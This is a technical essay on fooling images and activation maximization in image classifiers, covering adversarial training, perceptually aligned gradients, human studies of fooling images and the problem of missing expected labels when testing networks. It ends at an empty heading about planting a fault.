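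Many combinations of pixels hardly vary across photographs, even though nearly every individual pixel does. Salvatore and colleagues tried to count the directions a network accepts. They started from static, with random pixel values between 0 and 1, and used gradient ascent to raise the logarithm of a class's probability. After each step, they moved any value outside that range back to the nearest limit. They stopped once the network's confidence in the class exceeded 90%.

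They repeated this many times for each class and computed the participation ratio of the resulting images,

d_PR = (λ₁ + … + λ_D)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_D²),

where the λs are the variances of the images along the D main directions of variation. If all the variances are equal, the ratio is D. If only one direction varies, it is 1. The two-pixel images above, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1 within each class, have a ratio of 1.1, because they vary almost entirely in their common brightness.

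CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 pixel values. Photographs of one class had a participation ratio of about 10, while images from the search on a network with 94.78% accuracy had a ratio of about 3,060. ImageNet images have 150,528 values. Photographs had a ratio of roughly 20, while images from the search on an ordinary ResNet-50 had a ratio of more than 130,000.

CLIP gave similar results even though it learned from images paired with text and has no fixed list of classes. Salvatore and colleagues required a similarity score of at least 0.6 between image and description, whereas photographs typically score about 0.3 with a short description. The participation ratio again exceeded 130,000. A meaningless string of letters gave the same result as a description such as "a photo of a bedroom".

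Salvatore and colleagues infer that networks accept exponentially more images of a class than people do, but the participation ratio counts directions of variation, not the share of all images that the network accepts. The ratio also depends on where the searches began. For the classes with the highest ratios, the search moved only a short distance from the initial static, so much of the variety in the final images was already in that static. The result does show that almost any patch of static lies close to an image the network classifies with confidence.

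A search that begins in static can therefore reach high confidence while the image is still static. But the starting point alone doesn't explain the noise. When Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019) started from photographs and followed an ordinary network's gradient toward another class, the photographs only came to look grainy (*Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*).

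### Networks trained to resist small changes

If the cause lies in what a network learned, changing the training while keeping the design should change the images. Adversarial training provides this comparison. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss L(x, y), which measures how badly the network does on image x with correct label y. Adversarial training instead reduces the average of

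max L(x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

the worst loss that any change δ of size at most ε can cause. A short gradient search looks for such a change at each training step. The network thus learns to ignore many of the small patterns that a search would otherwise exploit.

Tsipras and colleagues compared networks of the same design after ordinary and adversarial training. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of real images. The gradient looked like noise for the ordinary networks and followed edges and other visible features for the adversarially trained ones.

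They then started from test images and changed them along the gradient to increase the loss, with the same limit on total change for every network. On the reduced ImageNet, the change could have a length of up to 40, although adversarial training had used changes no longer than 1. The ordinary network's images became noisy versions of the originals, while the adversarially trained network's images took on features of another class and often looked like members of it. Because the networks had the same strides and pooling, these alone can't determine whether the search ends in noise.

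Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, used an adversarially trained ResNet-50 to produce images of chosen ImageNet classes. They maximized the class score with no penalty for unnatural images, and the results were recognizable and varied. They also maximized single activations inside the same network, which added features such as grass or sky to selected parts of a photograph, so the improvement extends to hidden units as well as class outputs.

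However, Santurkar and colleagues started each search from an image drawn from a Gaussian distribution fitted to the class's training photographs, rather than from plain static. Such an image is blurry, but it already has the class's typical colours and the smoothness of a photograph. The search also had to stay within a fixed distance of this image. The method contains no explicit prior, but part of the results' natural appearance may come from the starting image.

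Santurkar and colleagues also measured the quality of their images. The Inception Score uses another classifier to judge whether generated images show distinct, varied classes. Their ImageNet images scored 259.0, above the 233.1 of BigGAN, a leading image generator at the time. The Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images and where lower is better, was 36.0 for their images and 7.4 for BigGAN's. Santurkar and colleagues suggest that the Inception Score overstates the quality of their images, because images optimized against one classifier often get high confidence from another. Their network classified only 45% of ImageNet photographs correctly, so the legible images came with a large loss of accuracy.

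Kaur and colleagues asked whether the effect was specific to adversarial training. They used randomized smoothing, which averages a network's output over many noisy copies of the image:

f̂(x) = average of f(x + u),

where u is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They trained the underlying ResNet-50 on noisy images as well. During the search they estimated the gradient by averaging it over 20 noisy copies.

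The smoothed network also produced images that resembled the target class, both from photographs and from blurry starting images like those Santurkar and colleagues used. The images often lacked overall coherence. For example, a picture of a solar dish contained several overlapping dishes. With σ = 1 the search tended to produce a single object, while with σ = 0.25 it scattered features of the class across the picture. Kaur and colleagues didn't claim to know why robustness has this effect. Their main experiments changed both the training and the function that the search maximizes, so they don't show how much noisy training and averaging each contributed.

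The three studies show that training can determine whether the same kind of search ends in noise or in something recognizable. The evidence for resemblance to a class comes mostly from visual inspection, but the contrast with ordinary networks is large. The studies don't establish whether robust training helps by removing faint but useful cues or by making the network less sensitive in directions that real images don't use.

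Ilyas and colleagues worked out how the faint cues lose their influence in the Gaussian case. For a slightly simplified version of the problem, they proved that robust training replaces Σ with

Σ_r = Σ/2 + I/λ + √(Σ/λ + Σ²/4),

where I is the identity matrix and λ becomes smaller as the permitted change grows. The effect is to treat each direction as if it varied more than it does, with the greatest proportional increase where the real variation is smallest. Dividing by the variance then no longer strengthens the faint directions so much.

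In the two-pixel example, this formula gives a best input of length 1 of (1.00, 0.06) at λ = 10 and (0.88, 0.48) at λ = 1. At λ = 1, both pixels are bright and the image is closer to the class pattern (0.78, 0.62), but the classifier's accuracy drops from 84.8% to 82.9%. Tsipras and colleagues found a similar trade-off in deep networks, where adversarial training on the full datasets lowered accuracy on ordinary images.

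### Off-manifold robustness

*Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju, 2023) offers an explanation based on the unused directions. The paper assumes that real images lie on a manifold, a curved surface with far fewer dimensions than the space of all images. Some small changes to a real image lead along the surface to other plausible images, and the rest lead off it. A network is relatively robust off the manifold if changes that lead off it affect the output much less than changes in general do.

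For very small random changes, Srinivas and colleagues prove that this property is equivalent to having a gradient that lies mostly along the surface. A small change u alters the output by about the gradient times u, so the share of the effect that comes from changes off the surface equals the share of the gradient's squared length that points off it. If the gradient pointed in a random direction in a 3,072-dimensional space, about 99.3% of its squared length would point off a 20-dimensional surface.

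Robust training could reduce the share of the gradient that lies off the image manifold, even though its objective treats all directions alike. Srinivas and colleagues consider a penalty on the squared length of the gradient, which is the sum of a part along the manifold and a part off it. The network needs the part along the manifold to tell real images of different classes apart, so reducing that part eventually lowers accuracy. Training can reduce the off-manifold part without this loss.

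They checked this with ResNet18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 by several methods and to different degrees of robustness. They estimated the manifold with an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. To judge the gradients, they compared them with those of a diffusion model, which point towards more plausible images. The similarity measure they used for this comparison matches human judgements well.

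Ordinary networks were more sensitive to random changes off the manifold than along it. As the robustness term in training became stronger, off-manifold sensitivity fell first, while sensitivity along the manifold stayed about the same. In this intermediate range, the networks remained accurate and their gradients came to resemble those of the diffusion model. When the term was stronger still, sensitivity along the manifold also fell, accuracy dropped steeply, and the gradients no longer resembled the diffusion model's. Excessive robustness had the same effect with ImageNet pictures reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

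The decline at high robustness fits the idea that a useful gradient needs low sensitivity off the manifold and enough sensitivity along it. The decline is hard to explain if resistance to small changes is always beneficial. But Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge that they have not rigorously proved that robust training produces this combination in deep networks, and that the diffusion model is only a substitute for an ideal classifier.

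They also suggest that people find gradients meaningful when they highlight only the informative part of an image, such as a bird but not the branch behind it. To test this, they added the letter "A" to images of handwritten digits as a distractor. An adversarially trained network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter, relative to noise on the digit, than an ordinary network was.

A linear model gives zero weight to a pixel that is uncorrelated with the label only if that pixel is also uncorrelated with the informative pixels. Srinivas and colleagues argue that the first condition is enough. But in the two-pixel example with d = (1, 0), the second pixel has no correlation with the class, and the best weights are (5.26, −4.74) because that pixel helps to cancel the lighting.

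The same example shows a limit of the manifold explanation. Two-pixel images vary in both dimensions, so the contrast (0.94, −0.34) doesn't lead off any surface, and making the model insensitive to impossible changes would not remove it. In the calculation based on Ilyas and colleagues, robust training removes the contrast because it also reduces the model's sensitivity to directions in which real images vary only slightly.

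Srinivas and colleagues measured gradients at real images, and their proof covers only very small changes, so their findings may also not apply to the images that a search produces. An unconstrained search can move far from any real image, where the gradient may no longer follow the manifold.

### How robust a network has to be

Salvatore and colleagues tested this harder case, because their searches began in static. They ran the searches on 18 CIFAR-10 networks that differed in robust accuracy, the share of test images a network still classifies correctly when an attacker can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 of its range. The more robust networks had lower participation ratios and needed longer searches to reach 90% confidence. The table covers four of the networks, with recognizability judged by eye.

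| Robust accuracy | Classes with recognizable images | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | none | about 3,060 |
| 43.2% | none | from 1,397 (dog) to 3,016 (frog) |
| 60.0% | dog, horse | 307 (dog), 289 (horse) |
| 71.1% | horse, dog, deer | 140 (horse), 133 (dog), 80 (deer) |

The network with 43.2% robust accuracy resists many attacks, but its images still look like noise. Even the most robust of the four networks gave recognizable images for only three of the ten classes. These results are less favourable than those of Santurkar and colleagues, whose searches began with colours and shapes taken from the class. The two studies used different networks and datasets, so comparing them doesn't show how much the starting image contributed.

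The 18 networks also came from many research groups and differed in more than their robustness, so the relation between robustness and participation ratio is only a correlation. The 90% confidence requirement may matter too. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about CIFAR-10 photographs that they classify correctly, so the search pushed them beyond the confidence that real images usually produce. Salvatore and colleagues compared the frequencies in the resulting images with those in photographs. Images from the more robust networks came closer to the natural balance between coarse and fine detail, but they did not reproduce the 1/f² decline in power found in photographs.

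## Why an unrecognizable image has no expected label

Many searches, including some on adversarially trained networks, end in images that people cannot recognize. The argument against using these images to check whether a network classifies correctly has three premises:

1. A tester can mark a classification right or wrong only by comparing it with an expected label.
2. The expected label for an image is the class of the object that the image shows.
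3. An unconstrained search usually returns an image that shows no object from any of the classes.

If these premises are true, testers cannot mark most images from an unconstrained search pass or fail by comparing labels. They can still run tests that need no expected label, such as checking whether the program crashes on an image.

### Whether the premises hold

Testers need an expected label because a test fails when the prediction differs from the correct label, however confident the prediction is. Taking that label to be the object shown fits the usual task of object recognition, which Dunn and colleagues describe as identifying which of k possible objects an image depicts. Seca (2021), in *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning*, instead treats the data as the oracle, so the label is whatever the dataset records. An unrecognizable image has no expected label under that definition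 either, because no dataset has an entry for an image that a search has just produced.

A tester could also define the expected label as the class for which an image contains statistical evidence. Ilyas and colleagues showed that patterns too faint for people to notice can help a network classify real photographs, so static might contain patterns that usually accompany dogs. But these patterns help with photographs only because they tend to appear when a dog is present. A search can produce the patterns without the dog, and anyone relying on the network to find dogs then gets a false answer. A tester who used this definition anyway would need a way to measure the evidence without the network under test.

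Whether a search returns a recognizable object depends on the network and the method, so it has to be tested. *Stretching Beyond the Obvious* reports an experiment in which 25 people sorted images into 12 categories. Some of the images maximized class outputs of ResNet50. People classified the images from an adversarially trained version about as accurately as natural photographs. They did relatively poorly on those from an ordinary version, even though the search was limited to adjusting the input to an image generator trained on natural-looking pictures.

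When an image does show a recognizable object, the tester can use the object's class as the label. Such images may still reveal few errors, because a search for a class keeps images that the network assigns to that class, and anything people recognize in them is likely to belong to the same class. For example, Nguyen and colleagues evolved a recognizable image of a chain-link fence, and AlexNet classifies it as a chain-link fence, so the test passes. To expose an error, the tester needs an image that plainly shows one class but that the network assigns to another.

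### The target class as the expected label

A hidden unit has no class name, so when a search targets one, the tester doesn't have even a candidate label for the image. Photographs that activate the unit might suggest a name for it, such as "round metal things", but that name describes the photographs, not the image from the search, and it could fit several classes.

When the target is a class output, a tester might use the target class c as the expected label. The search then guarantees the result. The gradient search by Nguyen and colleagues stopped only at 99.99% confidence in c, which left at most 0.01% for any other class, so

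f_pred(x*) = c

for every image x* that reached the threshold. If the tester sets O(x*) = c, the test only checks a condition that the image had to meet before the search stopped.

This test would miss even a serious fault. Suppose a programming mistake swaps the names of a network's "cat" and "dog" outputs. A photograph of a cat reveals the mistake, because the network classifies it as a dog. But a search that maximizes the output named "cat" returns an image that the network classifies as a cat, so the test passes when "cat" is the expected label.

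The result is less certain when the search maximizes a logit or stops early, because "impala" can then score higher than the target, "hartebeest". But this mismatch shows only that the search failed to separate two similar outputs. It would be a classification error only if the image showed a hartebeest.

A tester could instead give the image to a second network and expect the first network's target class. This test is not circular, because separate networks often disagree about fooling images. But if the first network classified static as a 3 and the second did not, the tester would have no reason to mark the second network wrong.

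### Ten images and two scores

Nguyen and colleagues evolved images of static for each digit from 0 to 9, and LeNet assigns each image to its target digit with 99.99% confidence.

LeNet scores 10 out of 10 if the expected label is the target digit and 0 out of 10 if it is "not a digit". The images and LeNet's outputs are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of oracle.

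A tester could have predicted both scores without running the test. The search had already produced images that LeNet classifies as the target digits. LeNet has outputs only for the ten digits, so it cannot classify an image as "not a digit". A badly trained network with the same ten outputs would also score 0 under the second oracle, and it would score 10 under the first if the search reached high confidence. Neither score would distinguish the bad network from a good one.

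"Not a digit" is a true description of the static, but that does not make it the required output. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* that classifiers learn to separate object classes from one another, not necessarily from arbitrary non-objects. A tester who wants the network to reject static has to add that requirement.

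The oracle's effect is easier to miss when the static is mixed with ordinary tests. Suppose LeNet classifies 89 of 90 handwritten digits correctly and the tester adds the ten static images. Overall accuracy is 99% if the expected labels are the target digits and 89% if they are "not a digit". If the tester leaves out the static because it has no expected label, accuracy is 98.9%, which measures LeNet's performance only on handwritten digits.

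### Asking people what the images show

The argument assumes that people cannot tell what these images show, which Zhou and Firestone (2019) challenged in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*. They showed participants 48 of the CPPN images that AlexNet had classified as familiar objects, told them that a machine had labeled the images, and asked them to guess the machine's labels.

In the simplest task, participants chose between AlexNet's label and a random label from the other 47 images. This task might be easy for superficial reasons, since anyone would choose "bagel" over "pinwheel" for a golden blob. A second task therefore used AlexNet's second choice as the alternative, which for the blob was "pretzel". Two further tasks offered all 48 labels at once. One group guessed the machine's answer, and another answered "What is this?"

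For the images that looked like static, participants saw eight images together, along with a label and five photographs of that class, and picked the image that matched best. Zhou and Firestone recruited 200 people for each task and kept between 161 and 185 for analysis.

They mostly reported how many participants agreed with the network more often than chance. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers instead calculated the average share of images on which participants agreed with the network. The table gives both measures.

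| Task | Chance | Participants above chance | Average agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network's label or a random label | 50% | 98% | 74.2% |
| Network's first or second choice | 50% | 91% | 61.6% |
| 48 labels, guess the machine's answer | 2.1% | 88% | 10.1% |
| 48 labels, "What is this?" | 2.1% | 90% | 10.0% |
| Eight images of static, match one to a label | 12.5% | 81% | 29.0% |

With 48 images and 48 labels, a participant who guessed at random would match the network once on average. Zhou and Firestone counted everyone with two or more matches as above chance, along with half of those with exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45% of blindfolded participants would count as above chance under this rule. None of the 335 participants in the two 48-label tasks matched the network on half of the images.

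Participants chose AlexNet's label 10% of the time on average, which is still almost five times chance. Dujmović and colleagues attribute this to two groups of images. A few, such as the chain-link fence, clearly look like their class. Others have a colour or shape that fits several classes, so participants could rule out some labels and guess among the rest. For about three-quarters of the images, the label that participants chose most often was not AlexNet's. For 21 of the 48 images, participants agreed with AlexNet no more often than expected by chance.

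To test the guessing explanation, Dujmović and colleagues changed the alternatives for ten of the images. The network classified one image, which contains a bright orange curve, as a volcano. Some participants chose between "volcano" and three random labels. Others chose between "volcano", "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp", all of which can involve such a curve. Chance was 25% in both groups. Across the ten images, average agreement with the network was 49.8% with random alternatives and 28.5% with similar ones. The researchers deliberately chose difficult alternatives, but the network had more than 99% confidence in its label with all 1,000 classes available.

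Agreement also depended on the choice of image. For the same ten classes, Dujmović and colleagues tested the evolved images that earlier participants had most often judged least like their class. Agreement fell below chance, although the network was just as confident about these images. For the images those participants had judged most like their class, agreement was well above chance.

Another of their experiments comes closest to unconstrained activation maximization. The researchers started with independently random pixels and followed the gradient until AlexNet or ResNet-18 assigned the image to a target class with more than 99% confidence. Participants saw three of these images alongside five photographs of the target class, then chose which of the three contained the object. Average agreement was at chance (one in three), and agreement was not significantly above chance for any single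 image.

The static in Zhou and Firestone's experiment came from an evolutionary search instead. They noted that close inspection reveals a small "object" in each image, often near the centre. That might explain why their participants did better, although the two tasks also differed in other ways.

Dujmović and colleagues also tested static evolved to pass for handwritten digits, as in the ten-image example. They asked 198 participants to choose among the ten digits, and agreement with the network did not differ significantly from the 10% expected by chance. If a tester used one participant's choices as the expected labels, LeNet would score about 1 out of 10 on average, a third score for the same outputs that scored 10 and 0.

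### Choosing a label and supplying one

In most of Zhou and Firestone's tasks, participants tried to predict AlexNet's answer, so even perfect agreement would not have supplied expected labels. A person can correctly predict an answer that is wrong. A test that used these predictions as expected labels would measure how predictable the network is.

The question "What is this?" avoids that problem. But the participants still had to pick one of 48 labels, and those labels were AlexNet's answers for the 48 images. They could not answer that an image showed none of these things. Choosing from a list L can be written as

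argmax r(x, y) over all labels y in L,

where r(x, y) is how much image x resembles class y in the participant's judgement. There is a best match for every image, even one that hardly resembles any of the classes. The best match can also change with the list. The golden blob might be a bagel if the alternative is "roof" and a pretzel if the alternative is "bagel". An expected label should not depend on which other labels the experimenter happens to offer.

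A person naming an object unprompted has to find a class that fits well enough without being told the candidates. Zhou and Firestone accept that people probably could not easily identify the target classes without some idea of the options. They also distinguish between looking like something and appearing to actually be that thing. For example, a cloud can look like a dog without anyone mistaking it for one.

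They reply that the comparison with people is fair because a classifier also has to pick the best label from a fixed list. This reasonably defends their conclusion that people and networks respond to some of the same features. But it does not help a tester, because both the participant and the network have then only picked the best match available.

Dujmović and colleagues collected unprompted labels while preparing their last experiment. They selected 20 images that at least nine of ten networks assigned to the same class, leaving out any that plainly showed it. Twenty people suggested three labels for each image, and the researchers used these to choose three competing ImageNet classes. Another 100 participants then chose among those three classes and the networks' label. They picked the networks' label less often than the 25% expected by chance, and they agreed with one another more often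 than with the networks.

Agreement among people might therefore supply a label when the network's target cannot. Reznik and colleagues measured such agreement on 1,008 images from the image generator BigGAN. They adjusted each image until two adversarially trained classifiers favoured different classes, such as "lion" and "container ship". Each image went to ten of the sixty participants, who chose between the two classes.

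A majority vote of the other nine participants predicted a person's choice 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. On images designed to make two classifiers disagree, the four classifiers matched people's choices only 48.6% to 51.3% of the time. Each choice matched exactly one of the two classifiers, so the average across all four had to be about 50%. But a single classifier that drew the same distinctions as people could have scored much higher. In a simulation that derived the human choices from one classifier's predictions, that classifier scored 85.5% to 87.9%.

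These images all contained object-like forms because the generator restricted what the search could produce. Reznik and colleagues note that when earlier researchers searched pixels directly for images that robust classifiers disagreed about, people often could not recognize the results. Even a large majority for "lion" over "container ship" establishes only that people find the image more like a lion than a ship, not that it shows a lion.

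### Several acceptable labels, or none

Ambiguous images are also hard to label, but because more than one label is defensible. Seca gives the example of a classifier that must name the most prominent object in a picture of a bucket with oranges, where either "bucket" or "orange" could be correct.

A tester can handle such cases by replacing the single expected label with a set A(x) of acceptable labels. The classification passes if

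f_pred(x) ∈ A(x).

For an ordinary photograph of a car, A(x) might contain only "car". For the image of the bucket with oranges, A(x) contains both "bucket" and "orange", so either answer passes and "church" fails.

For static, A(x) is empty, so the rule, applied literally, fails whatever class a classifier chooses, just as the "not a digit" oracle fails LeNet on all ten images. The tester can avoid this by applying the rule only when A(x) contains at least one label, which leaves static without a verdict.

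Disagreement among viewers does not show whether an image is ambiguous or unrecognizable. Ten people who must choose between "bucket" and "orange" may split evenly over the picture of the bucket because both labels fit, or over static because neither does. Reznik and colleagues asked participants to mark each choice as certain, hesitating or guessing, which could help separate the two cases. Letting people answer "none of these" or supply their own labels would separate them more directly.

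Checking whether networks disagree can also miss images that show nothing recognizable. Seca describes earlier work by Liem and Panichella, who looked for ambiguous labels by finding images that several models classified differently. But for the 20 images in the last experiment by Dujmović and colleagues, at least nine of ten networks agreed on the class, with a median confidence of 92.6%.

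## Substitutes for the missing label

Testers have four ways to judge a network's response to an image that nobody has labelled. They can reuse the label of the photograph the search started from, compare the network with a second one, require the network to reject the image, or plant a known fault and check whether the image reveals it. All four rely on knowledge from outside the image, and some of it, such as a photograph's label, is missing when the search starts from random pixels.

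### A label inherited from a seed

To avoid labelling every new input by hand, Sun, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Deep Neural Networks*, use a cheaper oracle. Let X be a finite set of correctly labelled images, which serve as seeds. A new image x′ passes if X contains some x for which

‖x − x′‖_p ≤ b and f_pred(x′) = f_pred(x).

The first condition is that the two images are close. The distance ‖x − x′‖_p can be, for example, the largest change to any single pixel, and b is the largest distance the tester accepts. Sun and colleagues would prefer to judge closeness by human perception, and they note that the right value of b depends on the problem.

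The second condition compares two predictions, so it can stand in for a correct label only if the network classifies the seed correctly. If the network classifies both a photograph of a cat and a slightly altered copy as a dog, the copy passes.

The oracle depends on a small enough change leaving an image's class the same, which testers have to check for each way of altering images. Sun and colleagues tested ten small digit classifiers with conditions on pairs of neurons in neighbouring layers. One condition is that a neuron switches on or off while the rest of its layer stays the same, and a neuron in the next layer switches as a result. For each condition, they looked for the smallest change to a seed that would satisfy it.

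Their tests met between 86.7% and 100% of the conditions, depending on the network and the type of condition. In 2.4% to 21.1% of the test pairs, the network gave two similar images different labels. A tester can therefore exercise chosen hidden neurons and still mark the results pass or fail, if the search starts from a labelled image and stays near it.

An image generated from random pixels has no seed close to it. Suppose the seeds are the 60,000 MNIST training digits, pixel values run from 0 to 1, and two images are close if no pixel differs by more than 0.3. A random pixel has at most a 0.6 probability of being within 0.3 of the matching pixel in a given seed, so the probability that all 784 pixels are is at most 0.6⁷⁸⁴. The chance that the static is close to any of the 60,000 seeds is therefore less than 1 in 10¹⁶⁹. An unconstrained search then changes the static only to raise a unit's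 response, not to bring it closer to a seed.

Applied literally, the rule fails such an image whatever class the network chooses. A larger b doesn't solve the problem. With b = 1, every image is close to every seed, so static passes whatever the network answers, as long as the network assigns at least one seed to each digit. Values in between don't help either, because the distance doesn't indicate what static shows. The Euclidean distance between static and any image made only of black and white pixels is typically about 16.2, whichever digit that image shows.

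Using the initial static as the seed instead doesn't solve the problem, because nobody has labelled that static either. The search is also meant to change the network's response to the static. If the prediction changes, the search has worked, but the tester still doesn't know whether either prediction was an error.

### Disagreement between networks

DeepXplore, the testing program by Pei and colleagues, needs seeds but no labels for them. It takes several networks trained for the same task and a seed that all of them assign to the same class c. It then picks one network, j, at random and changes the image by gradient ascent to increase

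Σ F_k(x)[c] − λ₁ F_j(x)[c] + λ₂ f_n(x),

where the sum runs over all the other networks, F_k(x)[c] is the confidence of network k in class c, and f_n(x) is the output of a neuron that no test has activated yet. The sum rewards the other networks for keeping their answer, the second term rewards network j for abandoning it, and the last term rewards activity in the neuron. The tester sets λ₁ and λ₂ to balance these aims.

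Suppose three networks are each 90% confident in c, and λ₁ is 1. Without the neuron term, the objective is 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.9 = 0.9. If network j's confidence falls to 20% while the other two stay at 90%, the objective rises to 1.6.

DeepXplore also restricts each step so that the image stays realistic. Under one restriction, it can only brighten or darken all pixels by the same amount. Under others, it can cover part of the image with a rectangle or add small black rectangles that look like dirt on a lens. It stops and saves the image when network j gives a different answer from the others.

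From 2,000 seeds, this procedure produced between 1,969 and 1,996 such images for each of three ImageNet classifiers. Pei and colleagues also tested networks that steer cars. One correctly steered left in a road scene but steered right, into the guardrail, when the same scene was slightly darker.

When an image has exactly one correct label and two networks label it differently, at least one of them is wrong, though the tester doesn't yet know which. A darkened photograph still shows what the seed showed, so the network that changed its answer is more likely to be wrong, unless all the networks had misclassified the seed.

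Pei and colleagues labelled images for retraining by majority vote among the networks, assuming that the majority was more likely to be right. When they added 100 such images to the training data of three digit classifiers, accuracy improved by 1% to 3% more than with the same number of adversarial or randomly selected images. The majority's labels were therefore good enough to be useful on altered pictures of real digits.

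The reasoning fails for an image that has no correct label. Suppose one network classifies a square of static as a 3 and another classifies it as an 8. Neither network has violated the specification if it doesn't cover static, and both have if it requires them to reject static. Either way, the disagreement doesn't single out one network as wrong. A third network that also answers 8 would create a majority, but "8" describes the static no better than "3" does.

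DeepXplore's objective does not exclude such cases. An image of static can serve as a seed whenever the networks agree on its label, and darkening it only produces darker static. The generated images are recognizable because the seeds are recognizable and the restrictions prevent changes that would make them unrecognizable.

Agreement doesn't show that the networks are right either. Pei and colleagues acknowledge that DeepXplore cannot detect a mistake that all the networks make, but they consider such mistakes unlikely among independently built networks. That is less reassuring for fooling images, because some of them fool several networks. Researchers can even search for images that make networks agree. When Nguyen and colleagues evolved images against three networks together, the networks' average confidence reached a median of 65.2% across the ImageNet classes.

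Networks can also be too similar for the comparison to work. Pei and colleagues trained variants of a small digit classifier and counted the steps DeepXplore took to find a disagreement. It found none within 1,000 steps when the training sets differed by one image out of 60,000, but took about 257 steps on average when they differed by 10,000 images.

### Requiring the network to reject the image

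A specification can also say what the network should do with images that show none of its classes. It might require the answer "none of these", or it might require the confidence in every class to stay below a threshold τ:

max f_y(x) < τ, taken over all classes y.

Once static has a required output, the tester can mark the network's response pass or fail. This works for images produced by a search that starts from random pixels, but someone still has to confirm that the final image shows no object, because some searches end in recognizable pictures.

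Nguyen and colleagues tried to teach networks to reject fooling images. They evolved CPPN images that fooled a network and added them to the training data as an extra class. They then trained a new network and evolved more images to fool it. The new networks classified ordinary images about as accurately as the old ones.

Retraining on fooling images didn't help with MNIST. The researchers added 6,000 of them in the first round and 1,000 in each later round. By the fifteenth network, fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, but the search still produced unrecognizable images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence.

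On ImageNet, one round of retraining reduced the network's median confidence in newly evolved images from 88.1% to 11.7%. The researchers had to add 9,000 fooling images, about seven times the number of photographs in an ordinary class, because retraining didn't prevent fooling without that imbalance. They suspect that retraining worked better on ImageNet than on MNIST because CPPN images are easier to tell from photographs than from handwritten digits.

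The ImageNet network had apparently learned to spot CPPN images in general, including recognizable ones. When Nguyen and colleagues showed it 70 recognizable pictures from Picbreeder, it assigned 45 of them to the extra class. A tester who wants the network to reject only unrecognizable images would count some of these answers as mistakes. The retraining used only CPPN images, so it doesn't show how the network would respond to static from a gradient search.

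#### Why confidence can grow far from the data

Rejecting images that the network classifies with low confidence fails if the network assigns high confidence to unfamiliar images. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proved that this must happen for a common type of network. Its neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into a finite number of regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

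Take an input x and multiply it by a growing number α. Because there are finitely many regions, αx eventually enters one that it never leaves. From then on, each logit changes at a constant rate as α grows, and the logit with the highest rate pulls further and further ahead. If there are two classes with logits 2α and α, the confidence in the first class is

1 / (1 + e^(−α)),

which is 73% at α = 1, 99.3% at α = 5 and 99.995% at α = 10. Hein and colleagues showed that for almost every x, the confidence in some class approaches 100%, unless two logits have exactly the same linear part in the last region. Dividing all the logits by a constant, a common way to make networks less confident, only delays this.

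The theorem doesn't apply directly to images, because pixel values have an upper limit, so Hein and colleagues also ran an experiment. They multiplied static by growing factors until an ordinary network was 99.9% confident, which took a median factor of 1.5 for MNIST and 8.1 for CIFAR-10. They then lowered every pixel value above the limit to the limit. On the four datasets they used, ordinary networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98.7% of the resulting images.

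#### Training on noise

Hein and colleagues tried two remedies. In the first, half of every training batch was noise, and the training penalized high confidence on it. They made the noise from random pixel values or shuffled photographs, then blurred it slightly. In the second, they searched near each noise image for the image that produced the highest confidence and trained on that instead. The search could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

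They tested the networks on new noise and on noise optimized to maximize the network's confidence, again changing each pixel by at most 0.3. The second test is a form of activation maximization that targets a class probability and limits how far the image can change. The optimized images had no structure resembling the training images. The table gives the highest confidence that the network assigned to any class, averaged over the images.

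| Training data | Test images | Ordinary training | Trained on noise | Trained on optimized noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | MNIST digits | 99.1% | 98.7% | 98.6% |
| MNIST | Noise | 46.3% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| MNIST | Optimized noise | 100.0% | 10.2% | 16.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.9% | 94.6% | 94.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Noise | 82.5% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Optimized noise | 100.0% | 98.5% | 11.2% |
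| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 photographs | 76.4% | 76.1% | 76.4% |

With ten classes, the network's highest confidence cannot fall below 10%. After training on plain noise, the CIFAR-10 network rejected such noise, but a short search still found nearby images that it classified with near certainty. Only training on optimized noise prevented this. The error rate on ordinary CIFAR-10 test images hardly changed, from 8.87% with ordinary training to 8.44% with optimized noise.

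A tester can turn these averages into a rejection rule. If the tester sets τ so that the network accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs, the ordinary network also accepts all of the optimized noise, while the network trained on optimized noise accepts 0.8% of it.

#### How much a rejection test covers

A network that passes a rejection test may still fail on other unrecognizable images. Hein and colleagues trained another network on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, and on optimized noise. Its confidence on optimized noise then averaged 10.1%. But when they scaled up static and clipped the pixel values to the allowed range, the same network was more than 95% confident about 50.2% of the images.

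Rejecting noise also doesn't guarantee rejecting unfamiliar objects. CIFAR-100 contains photographs of classes that CIFAR-10 lacks, and these are the images in such a comparison closest to what a deployed classifier might meet. The CIFAR-10 network's confidence on these photographs was 76.4% both with ordinary training and with training on optimized noise.

These experiments used networks from 2014 and 2018, but the fooling images in *SPOOF* show that newer networks have not outgrown the problem.

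A network that rejects every unrecognizable image may still confuse cats with dogs. A program that answers "none of these" to every image would pass all the rejection tests but be useless as a classifier. Similarly, if an image of static activates a neuron that no other test has reached and the network rejects the image, the test passes and increases coverage, but the tester still doesn't know how the network classifies real images that activate that neuron.

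### Planting a fault

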